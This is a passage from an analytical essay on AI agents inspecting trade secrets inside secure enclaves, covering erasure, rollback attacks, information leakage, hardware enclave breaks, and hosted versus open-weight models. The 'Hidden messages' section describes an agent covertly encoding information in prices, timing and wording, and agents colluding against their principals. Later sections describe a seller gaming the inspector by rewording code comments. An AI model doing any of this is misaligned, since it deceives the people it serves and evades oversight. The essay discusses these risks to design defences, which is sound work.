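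This works only if the key covers every copy, including those the model has made in its own words. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) studied assistants that keep a long-term memory of their users. If Alice tells her assistant a new door code, the assistant may write it into a summary of the day and later into her profile. Deleting her message leaves both copies in place. The researchers found that the delete function in mem0, a popular memory tool, wrote the old text into a history table.

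Researchers planted secrets in long conversations, had language models write memories from them, and then asked the system to forget the messages containing the secrets. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and the current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets from the memory the largest model wrote. When each item had its own key and the system destroyed the forgotten message's key, the attacker still recovered 67.

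Ameur and colleagues reduced this to zero by computing each summary's key from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the summary. Destroying one message's key then makes every text that could have drawn on that message unreadable, even in old backups. This also erases memories that contain nothing from the message. When the model summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1 percent of the messages erased 73 percent of its summaries and notes. That share fell to 3.8 percent when the model worked from only four messages at a time.

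An inspector that serves one session can avoid this problem by destroying everything. The problem matters more for an agent in an information market, which has to forget the documents it rejected but keep those it bought. The agent can't safely keep any notes it wrote while it could see both kinds.

### What an attestation can prove about erasure

An attestation gives both firms good reason to expect the erasure, because it shows that the program they have read is the one that started. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* adds signed fingerprints of the model, the inputs and the output. Each signature also covers a random number chosen by the person checking it, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

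None of this proves that no other copy exists. The operator could cut the power before the program reached its last step and keep the disk. A well-designed program therefore holds its key only in the enclave's memory and writes nothing unencrypted to disk, so a power cut destroys the key too. The operator may also have recorded the small firm's encrypted upload, but can't decrypt it once the enclave's private key is gone. If the inspector calls a hosted model, the attestation doesn't cover the provider's logs.

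In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics processors had no built-in way to guarantee that they kept no data from one job to the next, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again.

### Asking the same enclave twice

A limit on the number of questions a buyer can ask works only if the program in the enclave keeps at least a count of them after erasing everything else. An attacker may be able to reset that count.

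*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that allows ten guesses at a password and stores the count on disk. In a rollback attack, an attacker uses up some guesses, crashes the machine, restores a copy of the disk from before the first guess and restarts. The program then reads a count of zero and allows ten more guesses. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that an enclave protects a program only while it is running. *Chimera* (2026) still lists rollback as a gap in today's enclaves.

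Suppose the large firm is allowed to test the algorithm only once, but the operator helps it restore the earlier state after each verdict and test again with different log files. Each test still checks only whether the files shrink by another 15 percent, but the firm can choose files that make the answer revealing. One set might contain only repeated timestamps and another only long runs of zeros. After enough rounds, the firm's engineers would know which patterns the algorithm exploits.

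The usual defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) explains how several systems use one. The program takes a fingerprint of all its stored data, combines it with the current count and signs the result. An older copy carries an older count, so the program can reject it. Chu and colleagues instead copy every change to other machines, so the program can recover the correct state. In most of their tests, this slowed the program by no more than 19 percent. An inspector needs only to detect the attack and refuse to run, because losing a session is much less harmful than giving away extra verdicts.

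The compression example has a simpler defence. The enclave creates a new key every time it starts and never saves it, so a restarted enclave can't read code that the small firm encrypted for the previous one. The small firm would have to send its code again, which it could refuse to do.

This doesn't help a seller who wants to leave a secret with a buyer, or with a marketplace, and let someone test it without him. Cryptographers designed one-time programs for situations like this. Each accepts one input, gives one answer and never works again. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) points out that software alone can't do this, since anyone can copy it before running it. The original 2008 design by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum relied on a hypothetical chip that holds two strings, reveals whichever one the user picks and destroys the other. The seller encrypts the test as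 a circuit, much as in multi-party computation, with two keys for each bit of the buyer's input, one for 0 and one for 1. Each chip holds the two keys for one bit and reveals only one of them, so the buyer can run the circuit on only one input.

*One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) replaced the chips with a whole computer, which the seller ships to the buyer. A sealed flag in the computer's protected memory records whether the program has run. In *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (2022), Eldridge, Goel and colleagues looked for a version that needs only widely available hardware. They used a "counter lockbox", which limits how many times someone can try to open it.

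One-time programs mainly stop the buyer from getting a second answer, even by restarting the machine. Schlegel and Sun regard them as a way to make forgetting credible, but they are perhaps better described as a limit on output.

### How much an answer can carry

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. An output with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits.

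| Output | Possible values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or "time ran out" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| A price below $1,000,000, in steps of $10,000 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| A price below $1,000,000, in whole cents | 100 million | 26.6 bits |

Each verdict reveals at most one bit, but a series of them can reveal much more. If each verdict rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 20 verdicts can single out one of 2²⁰, or about a million. A buyer who could choose his own questions could find a secret setting this way by asking whether it is above 500,000, then whether it is above the middle of the remaining range, and so on. A single price in whole cents can carry more information than all 20 verdicts, and five such prices can encode a 128-bit encryption key.

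An honest verdict usually carries much less information than the maximum. Suppose one algorithm in ten is good, and the inspector says "yes" to 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 algorithms, 90 of the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones get a "yes". So 90 of the 135 algorithms with a "yes" are good, and a "yes" raises the buyer's belief that an algorithm is good from 10 to 67 percent. Only 10 of the 865 with a "no" are good, so a "no" lowers that belief to about 1 percent. On average, the verdict carries about 0.27 bits about whether the algorithm is good.

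The effect on what the buyer would pay is much larger than this figure suggests. If a good algorithm is worth $4 million to the large firm and a bad one is worthless, the firm would pay at most $400,000 before the inspection and about $2.67 million after a "yes". That is slightly less than the $2.75 million price under an NDAI agreement, because the inspector may be wrong.

Free text is far riskier. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* tested three small open-weight models that answered questions about private documents. When the questions were designed to extract names and other sensitive details, between 59 and 100 percent of the answers revealed some. An enclave alone would not have prevented these leaks, because the answers were its legitimate output. Training the models to resist such questions, and adding a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if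 necessary, cut the leaks to between 1 and 3 percent.

These results are encouraging, but Qwen3-8B both checked the answers and later judged whether they leaked, so it may have missed the same leaks twice, though a simple search for exact copies also found very few. The researchers had told the system in advance which details were sensitive, and it is much harder to list everything in a program that might help a competitor. The risk grows if the buyer can keep asking. If each answer had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 50 answers would be 64 percent.

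### Hidden messages

An agent that works for one side could hide a message in an answer that looks honest. Suppose a buyer's agent learns that the algorithm divides files into blocks of 4,096 bytes. It could offer $2,704,096 instead of $2.7 million, and the buyer could read the block size from the last four digits. This matters a great deal in a design that releases an offer first and lets the buyer turn it down afterwards, but hardly at all in an NDAI agreement, which releases the price only together with the invention.

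The timing and wording of an answer can also carry a message. An agent that may reply at any of 60 minutes can send 5.9 bits by choosing one. If a written report has ten places where either of two words would fit, the choice of words can carry 10 bits.

Some of these leaks are unintentional. A longer answer takes a model longer to write, so the delay may reveal how many items two private lists have in common. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* prevents this by making the model produce the same amount of text every time and discarding the padding. But its reported timings suggest another leak, because an answer that passes the check for sensitive content takes about 11 seconds and one that needs rewriting takes about 40. Unless the enclave holds every answer for the longer time, an observer can tell when the check found something.

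Four remedies follow fairly directly.

- **Fixed formats** remove the choice of words. Prices should be in large steps, and errors and timeouts should count as a "no".
- **Delayed output** removes the timing message if the enclave releases every result at an hour the firms agreed on beforehand.
- **Limits on sessions** cap the total. They have to cover all of a buyer's affiliates, or he can ask again under another name.
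- **Added noise** makes each answer less informative. If the enclave flips one verdict in ten at random, a verdict can carry at most 0.53 bits.

Noise makes the verdict much less informative when the buyer has only one question. If it flipped one verdict in ten, a "yes" from the inspector above would raise his belief to only 39 percent, instead of 67. Noise works better for a service that answers many questions about the same secret, but the enclave must give the same noisy answer each time someone repeats a question, so that the buyer can't average the noise away.

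None of these remedies can stop an agent from misusing the verdict itself. A dishonest agent could answer "yes" if the algorithm uses a particular method and "no" if it doesn't, and either answer would pass every format check. This is a strong argument for a shared inspector whose instructions both firms have read.

Knowing that an inspection took place may also be valuable. Schlegel and Sun give the example that if an oil company wants to buy someone's house, there may be oil underneath. Limiting the enclave's output can't hide that the inspection happened.

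### What the buyer gains

Erasure also protects the buyer. If the large firm turns the algorithm down and releases a similar one two years later, the small firm may suspect theft. The large firm can answer that its staff received only one word, from a program known to erase everything else.

To use this defence, the large firm has to keep the program, the attestation, the verdict and fingerprints of the inputs as evidence. These prove that the code didn't reach its engineers through the enclave, but they don't rule out other routes, such as a former employee of the small firm. The large firm would have a stronger case if it also recorded a dated fingerprint of its own research files before the inspection, because it could then show that it was already working on the same method.

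The firm is best protected when the verdict is "no". After a "yes", its engineers know that a better method exists, and the small firm could argue that this knowledge led to the competing project.

### The missing record

Suppose the large firm buys the algorithm after a "yes" and then finds that it damages one file in a thousand. The inspector may have made a mistake, the small firm may have hidden instructions to the inspector in its code, or the large firm's sample may have contained no files of the kind that fail. The inspector's notes would probably show which of these happened, but they were erased.

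Erasure affects more than single disputes, because developers can't correct errors that nobody sees. If two agents colluded against one of their principals, investigators would have only the final price as evidence. *AI Identity* (2026) describes audit logs and attestation as the evidence for holding AI agents accountable, and complete erasure leaves only the attestation. Bottazzi and Park had the same difficulty in their own research, and noted that outsiders couldn't see the replies of a seller's agent in a real deployment.

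The law may also require a record. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a permanent log of everything an agent does, acknowledges that this conflicts with people's right to have their data erased. It says that for high-risk systems, the logging rules in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act may override erasure requests. It also warns that the log records what agents claim to have done, which may differ from what happened.

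One compromise is a sealed log. The enclave encrypts its notes and splits the key, so nobody can read them alone. If each firm holds half, both have to agree to open the log, and a firm with something to hide will refuse. A better scheme is probably to give an arbitrator a third share and let any two shares open the log. The firms could agree to destroy their shares once a warranty period ends, after which the arbitrator's share would be useless. Until then, the log brings back some of the dangers erasure was meant to remove, since a court could order both firms to hand over their shares.

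The firms could also repeat the inspection instead of recording it. Erasure destroys the inspector's copy of the code, but the small firm still has the original, and the large firm still has its log files. If the enclave signed fingerprints of the model, the instructions, the inputs and the random numbers it used, the firms could load the same material into a new enclave and let an arbitrator watch. A firm that couldn't produce files matching its fingerprints would look guilty. The main problem is that language models don't always give the same output twice, even with the same random numbers, because small rounding differences can change a word. A repeat might therefore show that the inspector tends to make a certain mistake without proving that it did so the first time.

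### How much erasure is worth

The value of erasure depends partly on how likely the secret is to leak in other ways, as some invented figures show. Suppose the algorithm will stay valuable for ten years, and a stored session has a 2 percent chance each year of falling into the wrong hands. Erasure removes what would be an 18 percent chance of a leak over the ten years. But the small firm also keeps the code on its own computers. If these have a 5 percent chance of a break-in each year, the code has a 40 percent chance of leaking even if the session is erased, and a 51 percent chance if it is kept. Erasure therefore lowers the chance of a leak by 11 percentage points. If a leak would cost the small firm the $1.5 million it could earn alone, erasure is worth about $160,000, minus the cost of any disputes that a record would have settled.

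Better evidence could replace these guesses. Security researchers could take over machines after real inspections and try to recover the secrets, as Ameur and colleagues did with assistants' memories. They would need to examine graphics memory and crash reports as well as disks. A marketplace could keep its output limits fixed and offer erasure to a randomly chosen group of sellers, to see whether they disclose more valuable secrets than the others. It could also keep sealed logs for a sample of deals and count how often opening one changes the outcome of a dispute.

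## Whether secure hardware can protect a valuable secret

Erasure protects the small firm's code after the inspection, but someone could still steal it by breaking into the enclave while the inspector is reading. Stephenson and colleagues accept this possibility and estimate how valuable a secret would have to be for stealing it to be worth the risk. That value is the limit Φ, which is a given in Theorem 1.

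### Splitting a secret among providers

Their scheme uses several enclaves, each belonging to a different provider. The seller splits the secret so that any k of the providers can rebuild it, but a smaller group learns nothing.

With k = 2, the seller can pick a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and give each provider one point on it. A line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere, so a provider with one point knows nothing about the secret, but two points determine the line. With k = 3, the seller uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In practice, he would encrypt the file and split only the key.

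Suppose k providers collude to steal a secret worth ω and share the proceeds equally. If nobody detects the theft, each gains ω/k. If somebody does, which happens with probability p_k, each gains nothing and pays a penalty C. Theft doesn't pay as long as

(1 − p_k) × ω/k ≤ p_k × C, which means ω ≤ Φ = k × p_k × C/(1 − p_k).

The chance of detection is p_k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^γ), where p is the chance of detecting a break-in at one provider. If γ = 1, a conspiracy is no easier to detect than separate break-ins. A larger γ makes it easier to detect, perhaps because more people might talk. These formulas come from the paper's appendix. At one point, the main text instead gives the chance of detection as p^k, which would make a larger conspiracy harder to detect, and then states a bound that doesn't follow from it.

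Stephenson and colleagues assume that a provider caught stealing loses all its future profit from enclave services. They use a forecast of $15 billion a year for the whole market. With a 25 percent profit margin and a 10 percent discount rate, the present value of the profit is $37.5 billion. Dividing this among five providers gives a penalty, C, of $7.5 billion. With p = 0.005, k = 3 and γ = 2, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4 percent, and Φ is about $1 billion.

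They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result changes a lot with them.

| Assumptions | Chance of detection | Largest safe secret |
|---|---|---|
| Three providers must collude, γ = 2 | 4.4% | $1.04 billion |
| Three providers must collude, γ = 1 | 1.5% | $341 million |
| One enclave holds the whole secret | 0.5% | $38 million |
| One enclave, and the provider loses only a tenth of its enclave business | 0.5% | $3.8 million |

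The last limit is slightly below the $4 million that the compression algorithm is worth to the large firm.

The figures for one enclave probably apply to an AI inspector. The model has to read the code, so the program normally has to rebuild the code inside a single enclave, whose operator would need no accomplices to steal it. The providers could keep the secret split by running the model as a multi-party computation, but this would be far too slow for a long inspection. Splitting therefore mainly protects the secret in storage.

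The limit also applies to the combined value of everything a provider could steal at once. If one break-in exposes many sessions, the provider pays the penalty only once, so a $38 million limit allows it to hold only nine $4 million algorithms at a time.

### Attacks that need a visit to the machine

Since late 2025, researchers have published at least four attacks in which someone fits a small device inside a server.

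| Attack | Access | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access | About $50 | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations on some Intel servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with newer DDR5 memory, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
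| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 | A protected virtual machine's memory and forged attestations on Intel, with more limited effects on AMD |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, described it as a fundamental weakness in cloud hardware. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team used second-hand electronics. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, according to a news report that the security writer Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

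A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a single break-in. With a key from one Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations on any processor. A thief with such a key could run an ordinary program on an unprotected machine, present it as the agreed inspector and wait for the small firm to send its code, all without breaking into the enclave that runs the inspection. A dishonest seller could use the same trick to send the large firm a fake "yes".

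Nvidia's protection for graphics processors has the same weakness. A user checks an Intel attestation for the main processor and an Nvidia attestation for the graphics processor, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Chuang and colleagues forged the first and obtained the second from a different computer, which let them run AI workloads without protection and still pass both checks.

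The benchmarking paper also relies on the hardware to detect replay, in which the processor receives old data in place of new. A month later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that Intel's and AMD's server chips can't verify that the encrypted data in memory is current. Intel offers an optional stronger mode that would stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but wouldn't stop the attacker from forging the attestation of their own virtual machine.

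Intel and AMD don't treat these attacks as faults to repair. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still doesn't intend its products to resist physical attacks of this kind, and Chuang and colleagues report the same position from AMD. Both companies said the same about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

A software update couldn't fix the problem anyway. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that closing the gap that Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit requires a change to the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger memory protection but could encrypt only 512 MB. Intel gave up some of that protection to raise the limit to 1 TB for servers.

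### Attacks that need only control of the host

A cloud provider controls the software that starts and manages its customers' virtual machines. In 2026, several attacks on AMD servers used this software and required no physical access to the hardware.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the researchers obtained | AMD's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | The host's software | The ability to run their own code inside a protected virtual machine | Patches |
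| Fabricked | The host's software | Full access to protected memory, and forged attestations | Firmware updates |
| Mior | The host's software, including its start-up firmware | Access to protected memory, and forged attestations | Firmware dated August, with a further update planned for December |
| Skyfall | The host's software | Data from protected virtual machines | A processor update dated August, with a further update planned for November |

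The StackWarp attack affects five generations of AMD processors, according to a statement from the German research centre CISPA (idw's *StackWarp*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the Fabricked attack worked every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes attacking the same part of the processor "yet again". Intel's enclaves have had similar problems, and a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists two attacks on them in 2024.

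Patches make these attacks less serious. An attestation also shows how recent a machine's security firmware is, so the two firms can refuse to use a machine whose firmware is out of date. But servers remain vulnerable until they get the fix. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, Mior became public in November 2026, while AMD planned to give server makers the last part of the fix in December.

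The version check can itself fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's older Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so someone who has it could make an outdated machine look current.

### Who controls the machine

De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff are already inside the data centre, so keeping strangers out is not enough. They also mention tampering during delivery, and governments that can compel a provider to give them access.

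In the compression example, the large firm spends heavily on storage, so it could well be a cloud company. If the inspection ran on the large firm's servers, the firm would control the host software, the start-up firmware and the building. If it used that control to steal the algorithm, it could keep the whole $4 million value without having to find a buyer for the code. The small firm should therefore insist on a machine the large firm doesn't own. The large firm should also refuse to use the small firm's machine, because a seller who owned the machine could fake the verdict.

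With a neutral provider, the main danger is probably a dishonest employee, whom the formula for Φ leaves out. A technician who steals a secret doesn't personally lose $7.5 billion if his employer catches him. Suppose he would need $5 million to accept losing his job and perhaps his freedom. With p = 0.005, the formula gives a limit of only $25,000. The provider would need at least a one in six chance of catching him to deter him from stealing a secret he could sell for $1 million.

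### Whether a breach ends the business

The $7.5 billion penalty assumes that customers abandon a provider after one detected breach. Past security failures suggest that they are more forgiving. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers extracted the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses Intel enclaves to keep transactions private. When Chuang and colleagues broke it again, the network was still running and had a market value of $57 million. The timeline on Unmitigated Risk shows the large cloud companies expanding their confidential computing services while researchers kept finding new flaws.

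These cases don't settle the question, because they involve researchers publishing a flaw, not a provider robbing its customers. Deliberate theft would surely cost a provider more than a published flaw. But the provider could blame a flaw in the chip or a single employee, and the long list of published attacks would make either excuse believable. Losing a tenth of the business, as in the last row of the first table, seems at least as plausible as losing all of it.

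Detection may also be less likely than the model assumes. Stephenson and colleagues expect a break-in to leave traces, such as altered firmware or log entries. But in the DDRop demonstration, the researchers copied a virtual machine's memory and then put everything back, so its attestation still looked normal. Chuang and colleagues found that the operator of a machine in BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that handles millions of dollars a month, could use secret information to trade ahead of the service's users undetected.

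### What the defenders propose

Most of the proposed defences try to keep attackers away from the machine. Stephenson and colleagues recommend "proof of cloud", evidence that an enclave is running in a proper data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops this idea for confidential virtual machines. A stricter version lists individual processors known to be in secure buildings, and the small firm's program would release the code only to a processor on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting both methods. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines.

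This would fix a gap in attestation, which shows what software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a customer checks a genuine server but then unknowingly sends data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A list of approved processors would also make a key stolen from any other machine useless. However, proof of location can't protect the small firm from the data centre's owner or stop attacks like Mior that work through the host's software.

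Using chips from several manufacturers reduces the damage from a flaw in one company's chips, though DDRop affects both Intel and AMD. In an inspection, it also helps the firm relying on the verdict but puts the other firm's code at greater risk. Suppose the firms run the same inspection on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in, and accept a "yes" only if both machines return it. The chance that someone fakes a "yes" falls to 0.04 percent, but the chance that someone steals the code rises to almost 4 percent, because each machine holds a copy.

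Short sessions help against a thief who hears about the secret only after the inspection has started. They are less useful against a device installed months earlier, since DDRop needs no further visits. The firms would do better to draw one machine at random from a list of, say, 100 just before they begin. An intruder who had tampered with one of them would then have a 1 percent chance of seeing the code. The firms must make the draw themselves, because a dishonest provider would pick the machine it had prepared.

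Better tamper detection would raise Φ directly. If the chance of detecting a break-in rose from 0.5 to 5 percent, the limit for one enclave would rise from $38 million to $395 million with the original penalty. Since the chip may not detect a break-in, the evidence has to come from door records, cameras and regular checks of the memory modules, none of which would catch an attack through software.

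### Secrets that present hardware can protect

Today's enclaves seem good enough to protect secrets that a thief could sell for up to about $1 million, as long as neither party controls the machine. The machine should also have current firmware, use a processor from an approved list and sit in a guarded data centre with a reasonable chance of catching a dishonest employee. Most datasets, bug reports and ordinary business software fall within this $1 million limit.

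The small firm's algorithm probably does too. It is worth $4 million to the large firm, but a thief would get much less for it, because any company that bought stolen code would risk a lawsuit.

It would be unwise to rely on an enclave for a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or one that a government badly wants. It would also be unwise to rely on one for any valuable secret if the machine's owner is anonymous or is the other party to the deal.

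The $1 million limit is a rough judgement that new evidence could change. The strongest reason to raise it would be a new generation of server chips that detect stale data and withstand several years of independent attacks. Providers could also hire testers to plant harmless devices in working data centres and count how often staff find them, which would replace the assumed 0.5 percent with a measurement. Another test would be to lock money inside an enclave and add to it until someone took it. A confirmed theft by a cloud provider's own staff would be a reason to lower the limit, especially if the provider then kept most of its customers.

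## Hosted models or open-weight models in an enclave

An enclave protects the small firm's code only while the code stays inside it. The best-known commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on machines that the provider or its cloud partners control. If the inspector calls one of these hosted models, it sends the code to a machine that the attestation doesn't cover. DealProof has this problem because its agents run on Claude.

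The firms can close it by having the provider run its model in its own enclave, or by downloading an open-weight model and loading it into the same enclave as the code.

| Arrangement | Who could read the secret | Who can verify which model ran | Who can check the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with a no-retention contract | The provider, and anyone who breaks into its servers | Only the provider | Only the provider |
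| Closed model in the provider's enclave | Nobody, if outsiders have checked the program; otherwise perhaps the provider | Outsiders can compare fingerprints, but only the provider can examine the weights | Anyone the provider allows to read the program |
| Open-weight model in an enclave that both firms check | Nobody, unless the hardware fails | Both firms | Both firms |

### What providers keep

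By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' API requests for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit, with similar exceptions. Customers can apply for a zero data retention contract, under which the provider promises not to store prompts or answers once the model has replied.

These contracts have exceptions that could affect an inspection. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's Fable and Mythos models require 30-day retention unless Anthropic agrees otherwise. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the no-retention option from particular customers for particular models, after warning them in writing. OpenAI's machines may hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours, even under a no-retention contract.

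Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. This is a problem for someone selling a list of software flaws, because misuse detectors are designed to flag instructions for breaking into a system. The contract also doesn't cover Anthropic's tool for running code, which can keep data for up to 30 days. An inspector that has to test a compression program should therefore run it in the firms' own enclave.

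A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers without a no-retention contract. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with such a contract. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already saved under the order remained available for the case.

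If a firm had relied on the 30-day limit that spring, its secret would have stayed in storage for months because of an unrelated dispute. Customers with no-retention contracts were better off, but they still had to trust OpenAI not to keep their data.

### Monitoring records in the wrong hands

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that someone can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request separately may miss it. In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers".

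In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across related requests, but the records stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, likewise let customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys.

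Both systems suit a company that sends its own data to a model, but in an inspection they could give the secret to the wrong party. If the large firm holds the account with the provider, monitoring records containing the small firm's code could end up in the large firm's own storage, and the large firm would have the keys. The small firm or a neutral operator should therefore hold the account. If the small firm holds it, the program has to keep the large firm's log files away from the model, or the small firm could obtain them in the same way.

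### Paying for AI with knowledge

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised a broader worry in *The Reverse Information Paradox*, an essay of 12 July 2026 that Raj (2026) covered in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*. Nadella argued that a company buying AI has the reverse of Arrow's problem, because it must reveal what it knows to make the model useful. He was especially concerned that prompts, the way agents use tools, and people's corrections of the model's mistakes together show a provider how the company works.

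Nadella wants companies to keep this material within a boundary they control and to be able to switch models. Microsoft sells cloud services, and Ellison, in *Nadella’s ‘Reverse Information Paradox’ Says Enterprises Pay for AI Twice*, notes that Nadella's advice "conveniently points to Azure". Nadella's complaint that providers reserve the right to learn from customers' usage is also poorly supported by the current business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both say they don't train on such data without permission.

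A provider would learn little from a single inspection in the way Nadella describes, because it involves one document and no corrections. A marketplace that ran thousands of inspections would reveal much more, including what each buyer looks for and which kinds of secret pass inspection. The danger is greatest when the secret is a method for training AI, because the provider is then a potential buyer or competitor, and the small firm would be showing it the method without being paid.

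### Closed models in a provider's enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a provider could run a closed model without seeing its users' data. It distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the company that supplies the computers. The hardware can hide the weights from the company that supplies the computers, the data from that company and the model owner, or both the weights and the data.

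Under the design, the model's owner must be able to check which program receives the weights and where they go, but a similar check for the data's owner is optional. Without it, the data may still be safe, but its owner has to trust the model's owner. For the small firm, this would be little better than a no-retention contract.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes an early version of such a system, which was a research sketch and not a service. A request goes through these steps:

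1. The user's request arrives at Anthropic in encrypted form.
2. One server decrypts it, prepares it for the model, encrypts it again and passes it on.
3. A small program called the loader decrypts it and sends it to the chips that run the model.
4. The loader encrypts the answer before sending it back.

A separate keyserver gives the loader decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. Because some AI chips lacked full support for confidential computing, Anthropic still relied on its computer suppliers for part of the protection.

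This would make it hard for one dishonest engineer to steal the code, but Anthropic as a company would still decide which programs to trust. Anthropic was also exploring a version in which outsiders approve the programs and run their own keyservers. That would help the small firm much more, because an outsider could refuse to release the keys to a changed program.

Apple already lets outsiders check more than this. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a public log, and a device sends data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry there. Researchers can run the software on their own machines to look for flaws. Google said in November 2025 that not even Google could read the data in its own system, Private AI Compute. Both companies built these systems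 for features on their own devices, so the two firms can't use them to load an agreed program and limit its output to one word.

The Cloud Security Alliance published an introduction to OpenPCC, an open standard with free software that other companies could use to build something comparable. OpenPCC also hides the sender's identity, including timing and payment clues that could reveal it. This would be useful when just knowing that an inspection took place is valuable, as with the oil company that wants to buy a house.

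*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives a probability of about 70 percent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. OpenAI's Private Stack team is working on the problem. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk, the team's leader, Tetali, lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved difficulties.

Even a provider that published all its software would keep the weights secret. The two firms could check that the fingerprint matched the model they had tested on practice cases, but they couldn't examine the model or keep a copy.

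### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, each firm can run as many practice inspections as it likes on its own computers. It can also keep a copy of the model, so if the firms dispute the verdict two years later, an arbitrator can repeat the inspection with the same model. A provider may have withdrawn a hosted model by then.

A copy of the weights also makes it easier for the small firm to keep rewording the comments in its code until the model returns a "yes", because the firm can work unseen and calculate which changes would help. The firms should therefore again fix the code's fingerprint first. Hosted models allow some of this too, but the provider can notice the repeated attempts.

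The main drawback is that open-weight models are less capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months. A seller who can wait that long could expect an open-weight inspector about as good as today's best closed one. But the estimate combines results from many tests, and the gap could be wider for reading unfamiliar code.

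Speed is a smaller concern. The slowdown of up to 7 percent that Schlegel and Sun cite comes from 2024 measurements on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Most of it comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics processor. Calculations inside the graphics processor run at nearly normal speed, so the relative slowdown tends to be smaller for large models and long documents. Nvidia claims its newer Blackwell chips run almost as fast with protection as without it.

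The slowdown from running a model in an enclave hardly matters when the secret is valuable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, which eight graphics processors with 141 gigabytes each can provide. If each processor rents for $4 an hour and the inspection takes three hours, the bill is about $96, and a 7 percent slowdown adds about $7.

Using eight processors creates a security problem, though, because the secret also travels over the connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these connections out of their analysis, so the firms would have to confirm separately that the hardware protects them.

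### How much accuracy to give up

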